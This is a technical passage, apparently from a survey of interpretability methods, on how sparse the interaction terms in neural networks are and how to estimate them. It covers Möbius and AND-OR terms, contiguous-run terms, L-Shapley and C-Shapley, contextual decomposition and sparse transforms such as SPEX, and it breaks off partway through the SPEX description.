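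They tested the theorem on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using 1,000 sentences with ten maskable words in each. Monotonicity held for 85 to 90 percent of the sentences, and p averaged between 1.1 and 1.2. The models averaged 29 to 51 large terms per sentence, meaning terms with coefficients above 5 percent of the largest one, compared with computed bounds of 184 to 293 and a possible 1,024. Sentences that violated monotonicity had more large terms, 43 to 80, but still few, so monotonicity is not necessary for sparsity.

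The test of the first condition was weak. M was 9 and n was 10, so the condition excluded only the group containing all ten words. The test also left out sentences on which the model was unsure or predicted a word such as "the", and it used masked scores that had been adjusted by up to 4 percent of the total effect to remove noise.

### Measurements from 2026

Newer studies use the combined AND-OR decomposition and a wider range of models. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) examined image classifiers, a 3D shape classifier and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They split each input into ten variables, or nine for the 3D shapes. Ten variables give 2,048 AND and OR terms, counting those for the empty set. The average number of large terms ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models.

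They then kept only the 100 largest terms for each input and used them to predict all the masked scores. The R² was 0.997, with a spread of 0.002 across models. By comparison, if the 1,024 masked scores were independent random numbers, the best 100 Fourier terms would reach an R² of only about 0.43. However, they selected the terms by size and not by order, so we can't tell from this result how well single variables and pairs would predict the scores on their own.

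The same paper offers a new bound that doesn't assume a maximum order. It requires monotonicity and an average score that changes smoothly from one number of kept inputs to the next. The number of large terms is then at most M/(η · ε), where ε is the permitted error, η again measures how little the effects cancel, and M is now the smallest total effect, added up order by order, that can produce the observed averages. To estimate how large M usually is, the paper draws 10,000 random sequences of averages for each setting and reports the value that M stays below in 95 percent of them, so exceptions are possible. The bound is also loose, allowing 133 terms for every unit of M when ε is 2 percent of the output and η is 0.376, its mean for language models.

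Lou and colleagues found 50 to 150 large terms per prompt in models of up to 14 billion parameters, again with ten words per prompt. They also compared pairs of models predicting the same next word, using 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. The two models in a pair shared only 2 to 22 terms, where a shared term is one that both models had with the same sign, while 58 to 78 terms belonged to one model alone. If each model's roughly 80 terms had been chosen at random, one or two would have matched, so the lowest overlaps are close to chance.

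The few shared terms nevertheless accounted for 61 to 77 percent of the score among the newer models. These percentages compare net effects, after positive and negative terms cancel. If the shared terms add up to 3 and the others are +10 and −9, the shared terms get 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent, although they make up only 3 of the 22 units of absolute effect. Lou and colleagues interpret the cancelling terms as noise specific to one model, which would justify measuring net effects. Their choice of target word also favoured agreement, because the word had to rank high for both models.

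*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* covers 50 open language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Its plots show that the largest 3 or 5 percent of the terms closely reproduce the masked scores on multiple-choice questions. That can still be a large number of terms. One example question, which asks which of four animals does not lay eggs, has 13 words including the answers. This makes 16,384 AND and OR terms, so 3 percent is about 490, while all single words and pairs form only 91 groups.

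The study's main finding is that these terms are unstable under small changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". When such a change altered the model's answer, about half of the large terms reversed sign, and only 3 to 7 percent kept both their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of the large terms changed substantially.

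Low-order terms were the most stable. In the question about eggs, the term for "lay" and "eggs" moved only from 0.62 to 0.61, while the term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Some of this difference comes from how the terms are defined, because small random changes in the masked scores affect a four-word term about twice as much as a two-word term. Larger and fine-tuned models had more stable terms overall, but the improvement was mainly at low orders.

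### Why the counts may be too favourable

The first problem is the choice of variables. Ten words are a small part of most prompts, and these methods keep the other words in every masked version. An interaction with a word that is always present becomes a lower-order effect. If "not" always stays in "not bad film", then "bad" has a coefficient of 3, while "film" and the pair both have 0. The five nonzero terms have become one, and the negation shows up as a positive score for "bad". Treating "not bad" as a single phrase also leaves one nonzero term, with a value of 2.

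This affects the experiments directly. Ren and colleagues picked their ten words after excluding a standard list of common words, which includes "not". Zhang and colleagues selected meaningful phrases by hand. The prompt-sensitivity experiments on multiple-choice questions are less open to this objection, because every word of the question and answers could be masked and only the surrounding template stayed fixed. For open-ended tasks, the researchers did select or merge words, and they report the same conclusions about stability. Lou and colleagues defend using ten words on the ground that they aimed to compare the general pattern of large terms, which does not require a complete list.

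None of this shows how the count grows with input length. If p is 1.18, the theorem's leading factor n^p is about 15 for ten inputs. It would be about 229 for a hundred inputs if p stayed the same, but nobody can run a model on all 2^100 masks to check that it does.

The second problem is that the AND-OR split is chosen by searching for a sparse one. With ten variables there are 1,023 masked scores to match and 2,046 terms to match them with. Minimising the sum of absolute values always permits a solution with at most 1,023 nonzero terms, so at least half of the terms can be zero even for an untrained network. This doesn't explain the further drop to fewer than 100, and Ren and colleagues found similarly low counts with AND terms alone. Zhang and colleagues concede that AND and OR terms are not the only possible representation of what a network has learned. They describe their method as projecting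 the network's patterns onto these terms, and defend it as concise and intuitive.

A third concern is that most of the language models were small by late-2026 standards, with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and all had open weights. Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in sparsity from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and conclude that sparsity is not a by-product of model size. Lou and colleagues list the absence of larger and closed models as a limitation, which they attribute to the computation needed to run every masked version.

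The studies are also not independent of each other. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University co-authored the theorem and both 2026 papers that count shared or reconstructed terms. Wen Shen, another co-author of the theorem, is the corresponding author of the prompt-sensitivity study. A replication by an outside group that used every word of a short text as a variable and reported R² for each order would be more informative than another count of large terms.

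### Low orders during training

Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of the image classifier VGG-16 on separate halves of a dataset and checked which interactions both had learned. The two copies shared more than 70 percent of the first-order effect but only about 33 percent of the sixth-order effect. After 8 passes through the data, most of the effect lay in single variables and pairs. Middle and high orders became stronger again later, when the network began to overfit.

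Zhang, Cheng and colleagues observed a similar sequence while fine-tuning language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, 2026). In roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models mostly lost high-order terms whose positive and negative effects cancelled, and kept a smaller number of low-order ones. With further training, new high-order terms appeared and the gap between training and test error grew.

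Both results suggest that the reliable part of a network is of lower order than the whole. But high-order coefficients magnify small differences between two networks, so they would match less often even if the networks had learned the same patterns. A deployed model also contains its overfitted terms, so an explanation that leaves them out describes the model less accurately, even if the remaining terms generalise better.

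### Transformers: low sensitivity without additivity

Theory gives another reason to expect low orders in language models, nearly all of which are transformers. In *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved that parameter settings that make the output sensitive to many parts of the input are isolated, so small changes in the weights destroy the behaviour. Training is therefore unlikely to find settings that compute such sensitive functions, of which parity is the standard example.

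Low sensitivity limits what truncation can lose. For each input, take half the difference between the score with that input and the score without it, square it, and average over all masks. The result is the sum of F(S)² over all groups S that contain the input. Adding this up over the inputs counts every group once for each of its members:

total sensitivity = sum over S of |S| · F(S)².

Dividing by the variance gives s, the average order of the Fourier terms, weighted by their squared size. Every term above order k counts at least k + 1 times, so those terms can hold at most s/(k + 1) of the variance. With uniform masks this means

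1 − R² ≤ s/(k + 1)

for the best fit of order k. In the running example s is 1.68, so the best order-1 fit can lose at most 84 percent of the variance, and it actually loses 67 percent. For ten-input parity s is 10, and the bound promises nothing at any order below 10.

A model can have low sensitivity relative to its input length and still need interactions above order 2. If s were 5 for a text of 100 words, the bound would give no guarantee for terms up to order 2, and would guarantee an R² of only 0.5 for terms up to order 9. The theory also describes what transformers learn easily in general, and doesn't give a value of s for any particular model.

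At the lowest order, however, *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann et al., 2024) proves that attention cannot represent purely additive functions, the functions that single-word scores describe exactly. A simplified attention layer shows why. It outputs a weighted average of the values of the words it reads, with weights that sum to 1. If "good" has a value of 1, then "good good" also has a value of 1, whereas an additive model would give it 2.

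With ten copies of "good" and an output of 0 for the empty text, this layer outputs 1 whenever at least one copy remains. This function is an OR, which has 1,023 Möbius terms. The result assumes that masking deletes words. If a mask token replaces each missing word and receives the same weight, the ten weights never change and the layer becomes additive. Real attention weights depend on the words, so neither version describes a full model, but the example shows that the order of a transformer's terms depends partly on how one removes words.

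### Evidence for high orders

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng and colleagues, 2021) argued that networks readily learn very simple and very complex interactions but have difficulty with those in between. This older result seems to contradict a general preference for low orders.

However, as Ren and colleagues point out, that line of work measured complexity differently. It averaged the joint effect of two inputs over contexts of a given size, where a context is the set of other inputs that remain and its size is the complexity. The joint effect in a context is the pair's own Möbius coefficient plus the coefficients of all larger groups made of the pair and members of the context. A simple pairwise term therefore contributes equally at every level of complexity, including the highest.

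The averaging can also shrink the measured effect at middle context sizes. With ten inputs, a pair has one context of size 0, one of size 8 and 70 of size 4. If the joint effect varied independently from one context to the next, its average over the 70 would typically be about an eighth of its size in a single context. The finding is therefore compatible with networks whose Möbius terms are mostly of low order.

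The most direct evidence for high orders comes from *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which computed exact Möbius terms for two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. These networks consist of blocks, each of which adds a correction, called a residual branch, to the data passing through it. The study treats these branches as the inputs, and masking one means leaving out its correction. ResNet-18 has 8 branches and ResNet-34 has 16, so the study could run all 256 combinations for the smaller network and all 65,536 for the larger.

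Summed by order, the squared Möbius coefficients peaked at order 5 in ResNet-18 and at order 10 in ResNet-34. For ResNet-18's predicted-class score, orders 1 to 3 made up only 14 percent of the total and orders 4 to 6 made up 72 percent. The total was concentrated in some of the terms, but not enough to discard most of them. The largest 128 of ResNet-18's 255 terms made up 99.7 percent of the total squared size across all class scores, yet reproduced only 88 percent of the network's predictions.

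Yan and colleagues note that these percentages are not shares of the output's variance, because Möbius terms are generally not orthogonal. A comparison with random scores shows how much this matters. If all 256 masked scores were independent random numbers with equal variance, a coefficient of order k would have 2^k times that variance. Orders 1 to 3 would then hold 9 percent of the total, and orders 4 to 6 would hold 72 percent. The average order would be 5.3, compared with the measured 5.0. For ResNet-34, the average would be 10.7, compared with the measured 9.9. The measured distributions are only slightly lower in order than those random scores would produce.

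A likely explanation is that the networks were never trained with missing blocks. When Yan and colleagues multiplied every correction by 0.8, 27 percent of ResNet-18's predictions changed, and at 0.5, 95 percent did. Such a network probably fails the no-collapse condition. Shrinking the corrections did lower the average order, as their theory predicts for small corrections. At a factor of 0.1 it fell from 5.0 to 1.1, but the terms then described a network that no longer made the original predictions.

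## Keeping only contiguous tuples of a sequence

Joint effects in text, such as "not bad", often occur between neighbouring words, so one option is to limit the terms by position instead of by the number of inputs. A contiguous tuple, or run, is a block of tokens without gaps. A text of 100 tokens has 100 runs of one token, 99 of two, and so on down to a single run of 100, which makes 5,050 in all. Only 490 of them have five tokens or fewer. It is therefore practical to keep one term per run, provided that the terms still add up to the prediction.

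### A four-term formula for runs

Let v(i..j) be the masked score when only positions i to j remain. We want a term h(i,j) for each run such that v(i..j) is the sum of the terms of all runs inside i..j. Apart from i..j itself, each of these runs lies inside i+1..j or inside i..j−1. If we add v(i+1..j) and v(i..j−1), we count the runs inside i+1..j−1 twice, so we must subtract v(i+1..j−1) once. Solving for the new term gives

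h(i,j) = v(i..j) − v(i+1..j) − v(i..j−1) + v(i+1..j−1),

where the score of an empty run is 0. For a single word, this is the word's own score.

| Run | Calculation | h |
|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 |
| bad | −3 | −3 |
| film | 0 | 0 |
| not bad | 2 − (−3) − (−1) + 0 | 6 |
| bad film | −4 − 0 − (−3) + 0 | −1 |
| not bad film | 2 − (−4) − 2 + (−3) | 1 |

The six terms add up to 2, the model's score for the phrase.

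Each h(i,j) is also the sum of the Möbius coefficients m(S) over all groups S whose first word is at i and whose last word is at j. This follows from writing each of the four scores as a sum of Möbius coefficients. The first score, v(i..j), includes every group inside the run. Subtracting v(i+1..j) removes the groups without i, and subtracting v(i..j−1) removes the groups without j. Groups with neither i nor j are subtracted twice, so adding v(i+1..j−1) restores them once, leaving only the groups that contain both i and j. Every non-empty group has exactly one first and one last position, so it belongs to exactly one run term, and the run terms add up to the full score.

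In the example, h(1,3) combines m(not, film), which is 0, with the triple's coefficient of 1. For a run of ten words, h combines 256 coefficients, because each of the eight words between the ends may be in the group or not. We therefore can't tell from h which inner words matter, and large coefficients of opposite sign can cancel.

Combining the coefficients makes the terms less sensitive to noise. If the output errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the error in a run term has standard deviation 2σ for any run of two or more words, compared with 32σ for the Möbius coefficient of a ten-word group.

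Run terms also capture some kinds of redundancy with few nonzero terms. When the French detector reads ten French words, each word has a term of 1, each pair of neighbours has a term of −1, and every longer run has a term of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. That makes 19 nonzero terms, compared with 1,023 in the Möbius basis.

### Stopping at a maximum length

Truncation here means keeping only the terms for runs of at most k words. Their sum equals the total score of all k-word windows minus the total score of the (k − 1)-word overlaps between consecutive windows. If a run of at most k words lies in c windows, those windows start at consecutive positions, so the run also lies in the c − 1 overlaps between them. Its term is therefore counted c − (c − 1) = 1 time. Longer runs don't fit in any window, so their terms are not counted.

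For "not bad film" and k = 2, the windows are "not bad" and "bad film", which overlap in "bad". The sum is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1, but the true score is 2. The missing 1 is h(1,3).

For 100 tokens and k = 5, computing the sum takes 192 model runs, one for each of the 96 windows and 95 overlaps and one for the fully masked input. Computing the individual terms takes 491 runs. N-gram language models use the same arithmetic. If v were the log-probability of the kept words, the formula would be exact for a text in which each word depends only on the k − 1 words before it.

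Keeping only a five-token window masks the other 95 of the 100 tokens, so the model receives a fragment unlike anything in its training data. We can instead remove each run from the full text and measure how far the score falls. Applying the four-term formula to these drops gives sums of OR coefficients, which count when at least one member of a group is present. In the example, the score falls by 2 without "not bad", by 3 without "bad film" and by 3 without "bad". The two-word windows then give 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, which is exact.

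Limiting the length of runs limits a group's span, which is the number of positions from its first to its last, inclusive. It does not directly limit the group's order.

| Joint effect | Order | Span | Kept when stopping at pairs | Kept by five-word windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad", adjacent | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| "take", "it" and "easy", adjacent | 3 | 3 | No | Yes |
| "not" and "bad", 30 words between them | 2 | 32 | Yes | No |

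In a text of 100 tokens, the terms for runs of up to five tokens contain 1,551 Möbius coefficients, including those of groups with gaps, but cover only 390 of the 4,950 token pairs.

### L-Shapley and C-Shapley

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, use position to approximate Shapley values. A word's neighbourhood is the word itself and the k words on either side. L-Shapley (for "local") computes the word's Shapley value as if the neighbourhood were the whole text. The word therefore receives its equal share of every Möbius coefficient whose group lies inside the neighbourhood.

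With k = 1, L-Shapley gives 2 to "not", −0.17 to "bad" and −0.5 to "film". The exact Shapley values are 2.33, −0.17 and −0.17. The L-Shapley scores add up to 1.33 instead of 2 because only the neighbourhood of "bad" contains all three words, so "bad" gets its third of the triple's coefficient but "not" and "film" don't get theirs. For d words the method needs 2^(2k) · d model runs, which is four per word at k = 1 and 256 at k = 4.

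C-Shapley (for "connected") uses fewer masks. Chen and colleagues give the example of a review that reads "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." To score "not", L-Shapley with a larger neighbourhood would run the model on "It not heartwarming", which hardly anyone would write. C-Shapley considers only the runs U in the neighbourhood that contain the word. For each run it measures how much the score changes when the word joins the rest of the run, and multiplies the change by

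2 / ((|U| + 2)(|U| + 1)|U|).

The weight is 1/3 for the word alone, 1/12 for a run of two and 1/30 for a run of three.

These weights come from adding the words in a random order, as for the Shapley value. When word i is added, U is the unbroken run containing it if the other |U| − 1 words of U are already there and the two words just beyond its ends are not. This happens in (|U| − 1)! · 2! of the (|U| + 2)! orders of these words, and the ratio is the weight above. If separate runs never interact, only the run containing i affects its contribution, so the weighted sum over all runs equals the Shapley value. Game theorists call this sum the Myerson value.

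The printed weights assume that the run has a neighboring word on each side. If the run touches only one end of the text, it has one neighbor, and the same argument gives a weight of 1/((|U| + 1)|U|). If the run is the whole text, the weight is 1/|U|. For "not" in the example, the printed weights give 0.28, while the corrected weights give −1/2 + 5/6 + 6/3 = 2.33. The corrected result is the exact Shapley value because "not" and "film" don't interact when "bad" is absent.

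A word has (k + 1)² runs in its neighbourhood, so C-Shapley needs on the order of k²d model evaluations for d words. A faster version evaluates the model once on every run of up to k words, about kd evaluations in total, and fits the word scores by weighted regression.

### When the approximation is accurate

Chen and colleagues prove error bounds for both methods under conditional-independence assumptions. They take v to be the average log-probability of the model's output given the kept words, and they measure dependence with a quantity that is 0 when two sets of words are independent. For L-Shapley, the expected error is at most 4ε if the neighbourhood contains a set S, including word i, such that the dependence between i and any words outside S is at most ε. This must hold whichever other words of S we already know, both when we know the model's output and when we don't.

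For C-Shapley the bound is 6ε, and it also requires word i to be almost independent of all words that don't touch a run around i, once we know the rest of that run. This bound cannot hold with the printed weights. If a word in the middle of a text has the same effect in every context, those weights give it only 8/15 of that effect at k = 1, even when ε is 0. Treating the edges of the neighbourhood like the edges of a text corrects this.

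Real text rarely meets these conditions. They must hold even when we know no other words, but a single French word makes it likely that words 50 positions away are French too. The condition on the output excludes distant interactions almost by definition. If we know that a review containing "bad" received a positive score, "not" is more likely to appear elsewhere in it, so the two words are dependent given the output. The theorems also concern true conditional probabilities, whereas the experiments replaced missing words with padding.

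Those experiments used a convolutional network to classify film reviews averaging 326 words, another to classify news items averaging 43 words, and a recurrent network to classify questions and answers averaging 108 words. Each method could run the model four times per word, so L-Shapley considered one neighbour on each side of a word, and C-Shapley considered sequences of up to four consecutive words. Chen and colleagues masked the highest-ranked words in 1,000 test texts and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell.

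L-Shapley did best on film reviews, slightly ahead of C-Shapley, KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a linear model to the scores of altered texts. On news, L-Shapley and C-Shapley both beat the other methods. On questions and answers, C-Shapley did best by a large margin, while L-Shapley did poorly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recurrent network used phrases longer than L-Shapley's three-word neighbourhoods.

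These results show that masks over nearby words are a good choice when only a few masks can be evaluated. They don't rule out interactions between distant words. The film-review network also suited the method unusually well because its filters covered three words at a time, so words farther apart could interact only in the later layers.

### Phrase scores inside recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and update an internal state, which makes it natural to calculate the contribution of a run inside the network. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed a recurrent network for which this calculation is exact. Each character x has its own matrix W_x and vector b_x, and the state changes by

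state after x = W_x · (state before x) + b_x.

Because there is no other nonlinearity, the final state is a sum of one contribution from each character and one from the starting state. Each character's contribution is its vector multiplied by the matrices of all later characters, so it depends on the characters that follow but not on those before it. For t characters, the sum has t + 1 contributions instead of 2^t terms.

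If the network starts from a zero state and we mask words by deleting them, the contribution of the word at position s is v(s..t) − v(s+1..t), which equals the sum of all run terms that begin at s. With the running example's scores, such a network would give "not" 6, "bad" −4 and "film" 0. Every joint effect goes to the first word of its group. Assigning these effects to the last word instead would give −1, 3 and 0.

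Foerster and colleagues illustrate the method with the text "annual revenue". After "reve", the network would predict an "r", as in "reverse", but the contribution of "annual" changes the prediction to "n". Because the sum is exact, they can add up the contributions of a word's characters to get the word's total contribution. The average contribution faded quickly over about the first ten characters and more slowly after that. Prediction quality improved rapidly as the history grew to ten characters and then levelled off.

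On a Wikipedia text with 27 distinct characters, the network's loss was 1.58 bits per character, compared with 1.59 for a same-sized LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. On a larger news corpus it was clearly worse, with 1.36 bits against 1.1. The design also scales badly to whole words. With matrices the same size as in the Wikipedia experiment, a vocabulary of 50,000 words would need 2.3 billion parameters for the matrices alone.

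In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) developed contextual decomposition for ordinary, already trained LSTMs. An LSTM controls its memory with gates, which multiply one internal vector by another. For a chosen phrase, the method splits every internal vector into a part β that comes from the phrase alone and a part γ that involves other words. It assigns products of two phrase parts to β and products that mix the phrase with other words to γ. The value of β at the end of the text gives the phrase's score.

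The gates also contain curved functions such as tanh, and tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanh values. Contextual decomposition averages over the orders in which the parts could arrive, as the Shapley value does. With two parts, the phrase's share is

½ · tanh(β) + ½ · (tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)).

The interaction is then the score of "not bad" minus the scores of "not" and "bad", as in the formula for h(1,2), but with scores from inside the network.

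Murdoch and colleagues tested this on film reviews in which people had labelled every phrase. They selected phrases that covered between a third and two thirds of a review and had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each method's scores separated positive from negative phrases. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, compared with 0.58 for leaving the phrase out and 0.33 for Integrated Gradients. Contextual decomposition also clearly separated negations that make a phrase positive from those that make it negative, but that test covered only phrases of fewer than ten words with the negation in the first two words, so it gives little evidence about longer distances.

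One call to contextual decomposition takes about as much computation as one model run, so scoring all 5,050 single words and contiguous phrases in a 100-word text is possible but produces too many scores to read. In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) extended the method to convolutional networks and added a search that starts with single words and repeatedly extends the most promising phrases by one adjacent word, ranking each extension by how much it changes the score. For "not very good", the search produces a small tree in which "very" strengthens "good" and "not" then reverses "very good".

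For one review that an LSTM wrongly classified as positive, the tree correctly scored a phrase about the cast as positive and a phrase about the rest of the film as negative. The error appeared only when the two phrases joined. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes a test with 11 people in which building such trees was the only method that helped them pick the more accurate of two ImageNet classifiers more often than chance. On simple images of digits, it did no better than the other methods.

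### Moving from recurrent networks to transformers

The β part is supposed to come from the phrase alone, but its formula includes γ. When β = 1, the phrase's share of the tanh is 0.76 if γ = 0 but only 0.40 if γ = 2. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, identified this dependence on context as a flaw in both versions of contextual decomposition. If the score of "bad" already depends on "not", subtracting it from the score of "not bad" doesn't isolate the interaction.

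Their replacement, sampling and occlusion, needs only the model's outputs and so works on transformers:

1. Replace the N words around the phrase with words sampled from a language model.
2. Record how much the output changes when the phrase is masked.
3. Repeat with other samples and average the changes.

A variant applies the same averaging to the activations inside the network, but does not split the softmax functions that compute a transformer's attention weights. Both methods did better than the earlier ones on LSTMs and BERT, in automatic tests and human ratings.

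Another successor, HEDGE, divides the text from the top down instead of building phrases from single words, according to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022). *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that this procedure works with any architecture and avoids complicated derivations. Methods generally moved away from rules for each type of layer and back to masking.

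### Distance, syntax and idioms

How much windows lose depends on how quickly interactions weaken with distance. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, measured this with Shapley-Taylor scores for pairs of tokens. They studied GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in a masked one, on Wikipedia sentences cut to 20 tokens. For each pair, they computed the interaction's effect on every possible output token, then divided the length of the resulting vector by the length of the full output vector. The score therefore measures the size of an interaction but not its sign.

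In both models, the average score fell steadily with the distance between the two tokens and with the pair's distance from the token to be predicted. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat distant context more like a bag of words, in which each word adds its effect separately. If so, single-word terms would be enough for distant context, and windows would cover the rest.

The plotted averages support a more cautious reading, because they fall only from roughly 0.62 to 0.48 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.21 in BERT as the distance grows from one to six tokens. About three quarters of the effect remains at six tokens. Part of that remainder may be noise, since the scores were estimated from random samples and the length of a vector can't be negative, so random errors don't average out to zero.

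Singhvi and colleagues then compared word pairs that were the same distance apart in the sentence but separated by different numbers of links in its parse tree. In GPT-2, grammatically closer words interacted more in every statistically significant case, but the correlations were only −0.05 to −0.09. BERT's correlations were mixed, from −0.09 to +0.04. An earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (2024), used sentences of up to 50 tokens and reported a stronger link to syntax in BERT than in GPT-2. The difference between the two models is therefore uncertain, and grammar explains little of the variation in interaction strength in either.

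The result for idioms is more consistent. Tokens in a fixed expression such as "close call", whose meaning doesn't follow from its words, interacted more than tokens in an ordinary combination such as "near miss". Tokens in both kinds of phrase interacted more than the average pair of tokens the same distance apart. Because "near miss" is also a common combination, frequent co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the difference.

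### When windows are enough

Keeping only contiguous tuples works well for idioms, intensified phrases such as "very good", and negations next to the word they modify. It also works well for models that can combine only neighbouring words, and for predictions that depend mostly on recent text, as in the character network of Foerster and colleagues.

Weak distant interactions can still matter because there are so many of them. In a text of 100 tokens, 390 pairs fit in a five-token window and 4,560 don't. Suppose each nearby pair has an effect of size 1 and each distant pair has an effect of size 0.1. If all the effects have the same sign, the distant pairs add up to 456 and the nearby ones to 390, so windows miss more than half of the pairwise total. If the signs are random, the sum of the squared effects is a better measure, and windows keep about 90 percent of it. Measurements of interaction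 size alone, like those of Singhvi and colleagues, can't distinguish these cases.

One strong interaction between distant words is enough to make windows fail. In "not what anyone would call bad", suppose "not" and "bad" have their usual scores of −1 and −3 alone and +2 together, and the other words have no effect. No window of five words contains both, so the truncated sum is −4 for a phrase that scores +2. L-Shapley with four neighbours on each side also gives −1 and −3. Möbius terms up to pairs would give the exact score. With N = 2, sampling and occlusion leaves "not" in place in every sample, so it gives "bad" a score of +3, which doesn't separate the word's own effect from its interaction with "not".

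Raising the maximum length to six is enough to cover this phrase, and trees of phrases have no maximum length. A tree would show the score rising by 5, from −3 to 2, when "not" joins "what anyone would call bad". It would not show which of the five words "not" acts on, because the change combines the effect of "not" alone with its joint effects with all of them. Finding the pair "not" and "bad" requires a search that also considers groups of words that are not adjacent.

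Distant repetition causes the opposite error. If a review begins with "excellent" and ends with "superb", and either word alone is enough for a score of 1, a sum over short windows counts both words and gives 2 instead of 1.

Running the model once more, on the full text, and subtracting the sum of the terms kept by the windows gives the sum of all the omitted terms. For the distant negation, this difference is 2 − (−4) = 6, a clear sign that a long-range term is missing. A difference near zero is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since the terms for a distant negation and a distant repetition in the same text can cancel.

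## Finding a few large terms with a limited number of model runs

Comparing short windows with the full text can reveal that a long-range term is missing, but not which words it involves. One way to find those words is to score every pair in the text, and every triple if there is enough computing time. Newer methods search for the few groups of words with large terms without listing the rest.

### Estimators that list every group

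The software package shapiq includes several estimators that list all groups up to a chosen order, and Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, compare them. SHAP-IQ draws random masks, runs the model once on each, and uses every run to update the scores of all groups. Its estimate for a group S is the average over the sampled masks T of

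v(T) · (−1)^(number of inputs in S that T lacks) · w / P(T),

where w is the weight that the chosen interaction index gives to T, and P(T) is the probability of drawing T. SVARM-IQ works similarly but first sorts the masks into strata, which reduces the random error. KernelSHAP-IQ fits all the scores together by weighted least squares.

The list of groups soon becomes too long. Up to order 3, it has 1,350 groups for 20 inputs and 166,750 for 100. A least-squares fit with 166,750 unknowns needs at least that many model runs unless we assume more about the scores. The matrix for solving it takes up 222 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry.

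SHAP-IQ avoids the matrix, but its random error can grow with the number of inputs, n. Thies and colleagues prove that if every mask size is equally likely, the variance of its estimated Shapley interaction score for a group of k inputs (k at least 2) is at most proportional to n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. They also give functions for which the variance grows that fast. With the same number of runs, going from 20 to 100 inputs multiplies the bound by 5 for pairs and by 25 for triples.

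Kang and colleagues give a limit of about 20 inputs for such methods, but the limit depends on the interaction order. In their comparison, least-squares fits reached 63 inputs for pairs, 31 for triples and 15 for groups of four. The Shapley-Taylor index did worse. Its estimator didn't finish within thirty minutes on two of the three datasets, and its third-order scores had an R² of −711 on film reviews of 16 to 31 words.

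Listing every candidate term remains a good choice when there are few of them. For moderate numbers of inputs, Kang and colleagues suggest listing all the low-order parity patterns and fitting their coefficients with a penalty that favours zeros. They found that this usually predicted the model's scores on masked inputs better than Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf.

### Folding coefficients together

Kang and colleagues introduced the sparse Möbius transform in *Learning to Understand*. It finds the large terms without a list of candidates. An earlier algorithm could also do this, but it had to choose its masks based on previous results, whereas the new one fixes them all in advance. The transform builds on earlier work on sparse Fourier transforms and on group testing, which was first proposed for screening soldiers for syphilis. In group testing, a laboratory mixes several blood samples and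 tests the mixture, and a negative result clears everyone in the pool.

The transform puts the inputs into b pools and switches whole pools on or off. An input stays on only if all the pools it belongs to are on. This gives 2^b masks, and the Möbius formula can treat each pool as a single input. The formula then gives one number for each combination of pools, which is the sum of the ordinary Möbius coefficients of all groups whose members together belong to exactly those pools. Signal engineers call this "aliasing".

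For "not bad film", let pool A contain "not" and pool B contain "bad" and "film". The four masks produce the empty text, "not", "bad film" and the full phrase, which score 0, −1, −4 and 2, respectively.

| Pools | Calculation | Möbius coefficients in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | not: −1 |
| B | −4 | bad: −3, film: 0, bad with film: −1 |
| A and B | 2 − (−1) − (−4) = 7 | not with bad: 6, not with film: 0, all three: 1 |

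The last sum is large, so at least one of its three groups has a large coefficient. To find out which, we can remove one word from every mask and repeat the calculation, which drops all groups containing that word. Without "film" the sum is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, almost the same as before, so the main group doesn't contain "film". Without "bad" the sum is 0, so the main group contains "bad" and must be the pair "not" and "bad".

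If two large coefficients fall into the same sum, a second set of pools will probably separate them. Once the algorithm has identified one of them in the second set, it can subtract that coefficient from the first sum to identify the other.

Suppose K coefficients are nonzero and the rest are exactly 0. Kang and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed grows like K · n when the K corresponding groups are random subsets of the inputs, and like K · t · log n when no group has more than t members. Under the first assumption, a typical group contains half the inputs, unlike any group in the earlier examples. The second assumption is closer to how people expect text to work. In tests on three models with around 20 inputs each, a few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients were enough to bring R² close to 1.

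### SPEX step by step

Small errors in the scores made this approach fail in practice, so SPEX folds Fourier coefficients instead. It has four steps.

SPEX draws b random sets of inputs and builds one mask for each of the 2^b possible selections of those sets. An input is present in a mask if it belongs to an odd number of the selected sets. Applying the Fourier formula to these masks alone folds the Fourier coefficients into 2^b sums. With 100 inputs and b = 8, there are 256 sums, each containing 2^92 coefficients. Most coefficients are near zero, and SPEX relies on many of the sums containing only one large coefficient.

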